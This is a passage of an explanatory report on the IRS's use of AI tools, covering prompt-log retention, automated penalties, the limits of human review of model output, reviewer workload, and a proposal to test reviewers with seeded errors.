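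Records of AI's part in a decision may also disappear before anyone asks for them. The policy requires the IRS to keep logs of employees' prompts, the instructions they type into an AI tool, for only one year. The agency normally has three years to charge extra tax, and audits of large corporations take about that long on average. The finished audit report should remain in the case file, but by the time a dispute reaches court, the IRS may no longer have the prompts employees used to produce the report's first draft.

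### Does a human always decide?

Jim Clifford, who runs the fraud pilot, has promised that people will keep making the judgments. Most of the IRS's compliance tools work that way, but GAO found that two fraud tools act before any employee review.

The law also permits some decisions without a human. A supervisor normally has to approve a tax penalty in writing, but Congress made an exception for penalties that the IRS calculates automatically by computer. In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court upheld a penalty that IRS software had imposed with no employee reviewing it.

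Where a person does decide, the quality of the check depends on what that person sees. An examiner who receives a return with its three most suspicious entries marked can dismiss them or look for others, but people tend to start with what the software has highlighted. An employee who reads only an AI agent's summary cannot notice what it left out. The employee also sees only the returns that the model selected, so this review can correct mistakes about honest taxpayers who were flagged but cannot find cheats whom the model missed.

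Some errors can't be seen in any single case. Researchers found the higher audit rate for Black taxpayers only by comparing large numbers of returns, and an examiner who handled each file perfectly would not have seen it. Finding such problems requires monitoring the model as a whole, which is another reason the missing assessments matter.

The IRS does not appear to publish how long employees spend reviewing AI's output. A rough calculation suggests that employees who deal with refund fraud have less time for this than before. Identity-theft filters flagged about 13% more returns in the 2026 season, while the unit that stops fraudulent refunds had lost 18% of its staff by the previous autumn, so there were about 38% more flagged returns per employee. The increase is about 25% without the returns that the IRS cleared using only its own records. Many of the remaining taxpayers proved their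 identity online, so the increase in workload could be smaller still.

In an audit, by contrast, a field examiner may spend weeks with a taxpayer's records and has many chances to discover that the model was wrong. Having fewer examiners mainly means fewer audits, and doesn't necessarily make each one more hurried. The greater danger is in quick, high-volume decisions, such as releasing a refund or accepting a summary of a letter. Employees who have seen thousands of similar cases are more likely to overrule a high-confidence score that is wrong, but many of those employees have left.

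IRS policy requires employees to review whatever a generative AI tool produces before using it in their work, and those who don't can lose their jobs. This gives employees a strong reason to be careful but no extra time. A good AI agent might give them more time to think by doing the filing and sorting.

The IRS could test its human reviewers by slipping cases with known errors into their normal queue. If the test included 100 taxpayers the software had wrongly flagged and reviewers cleared only 20, they would be catching a fifth of the mistakes. Repeating the test in the busiest weeks of the filing season would show whether reviewers miss more errors when their workload is heavier.
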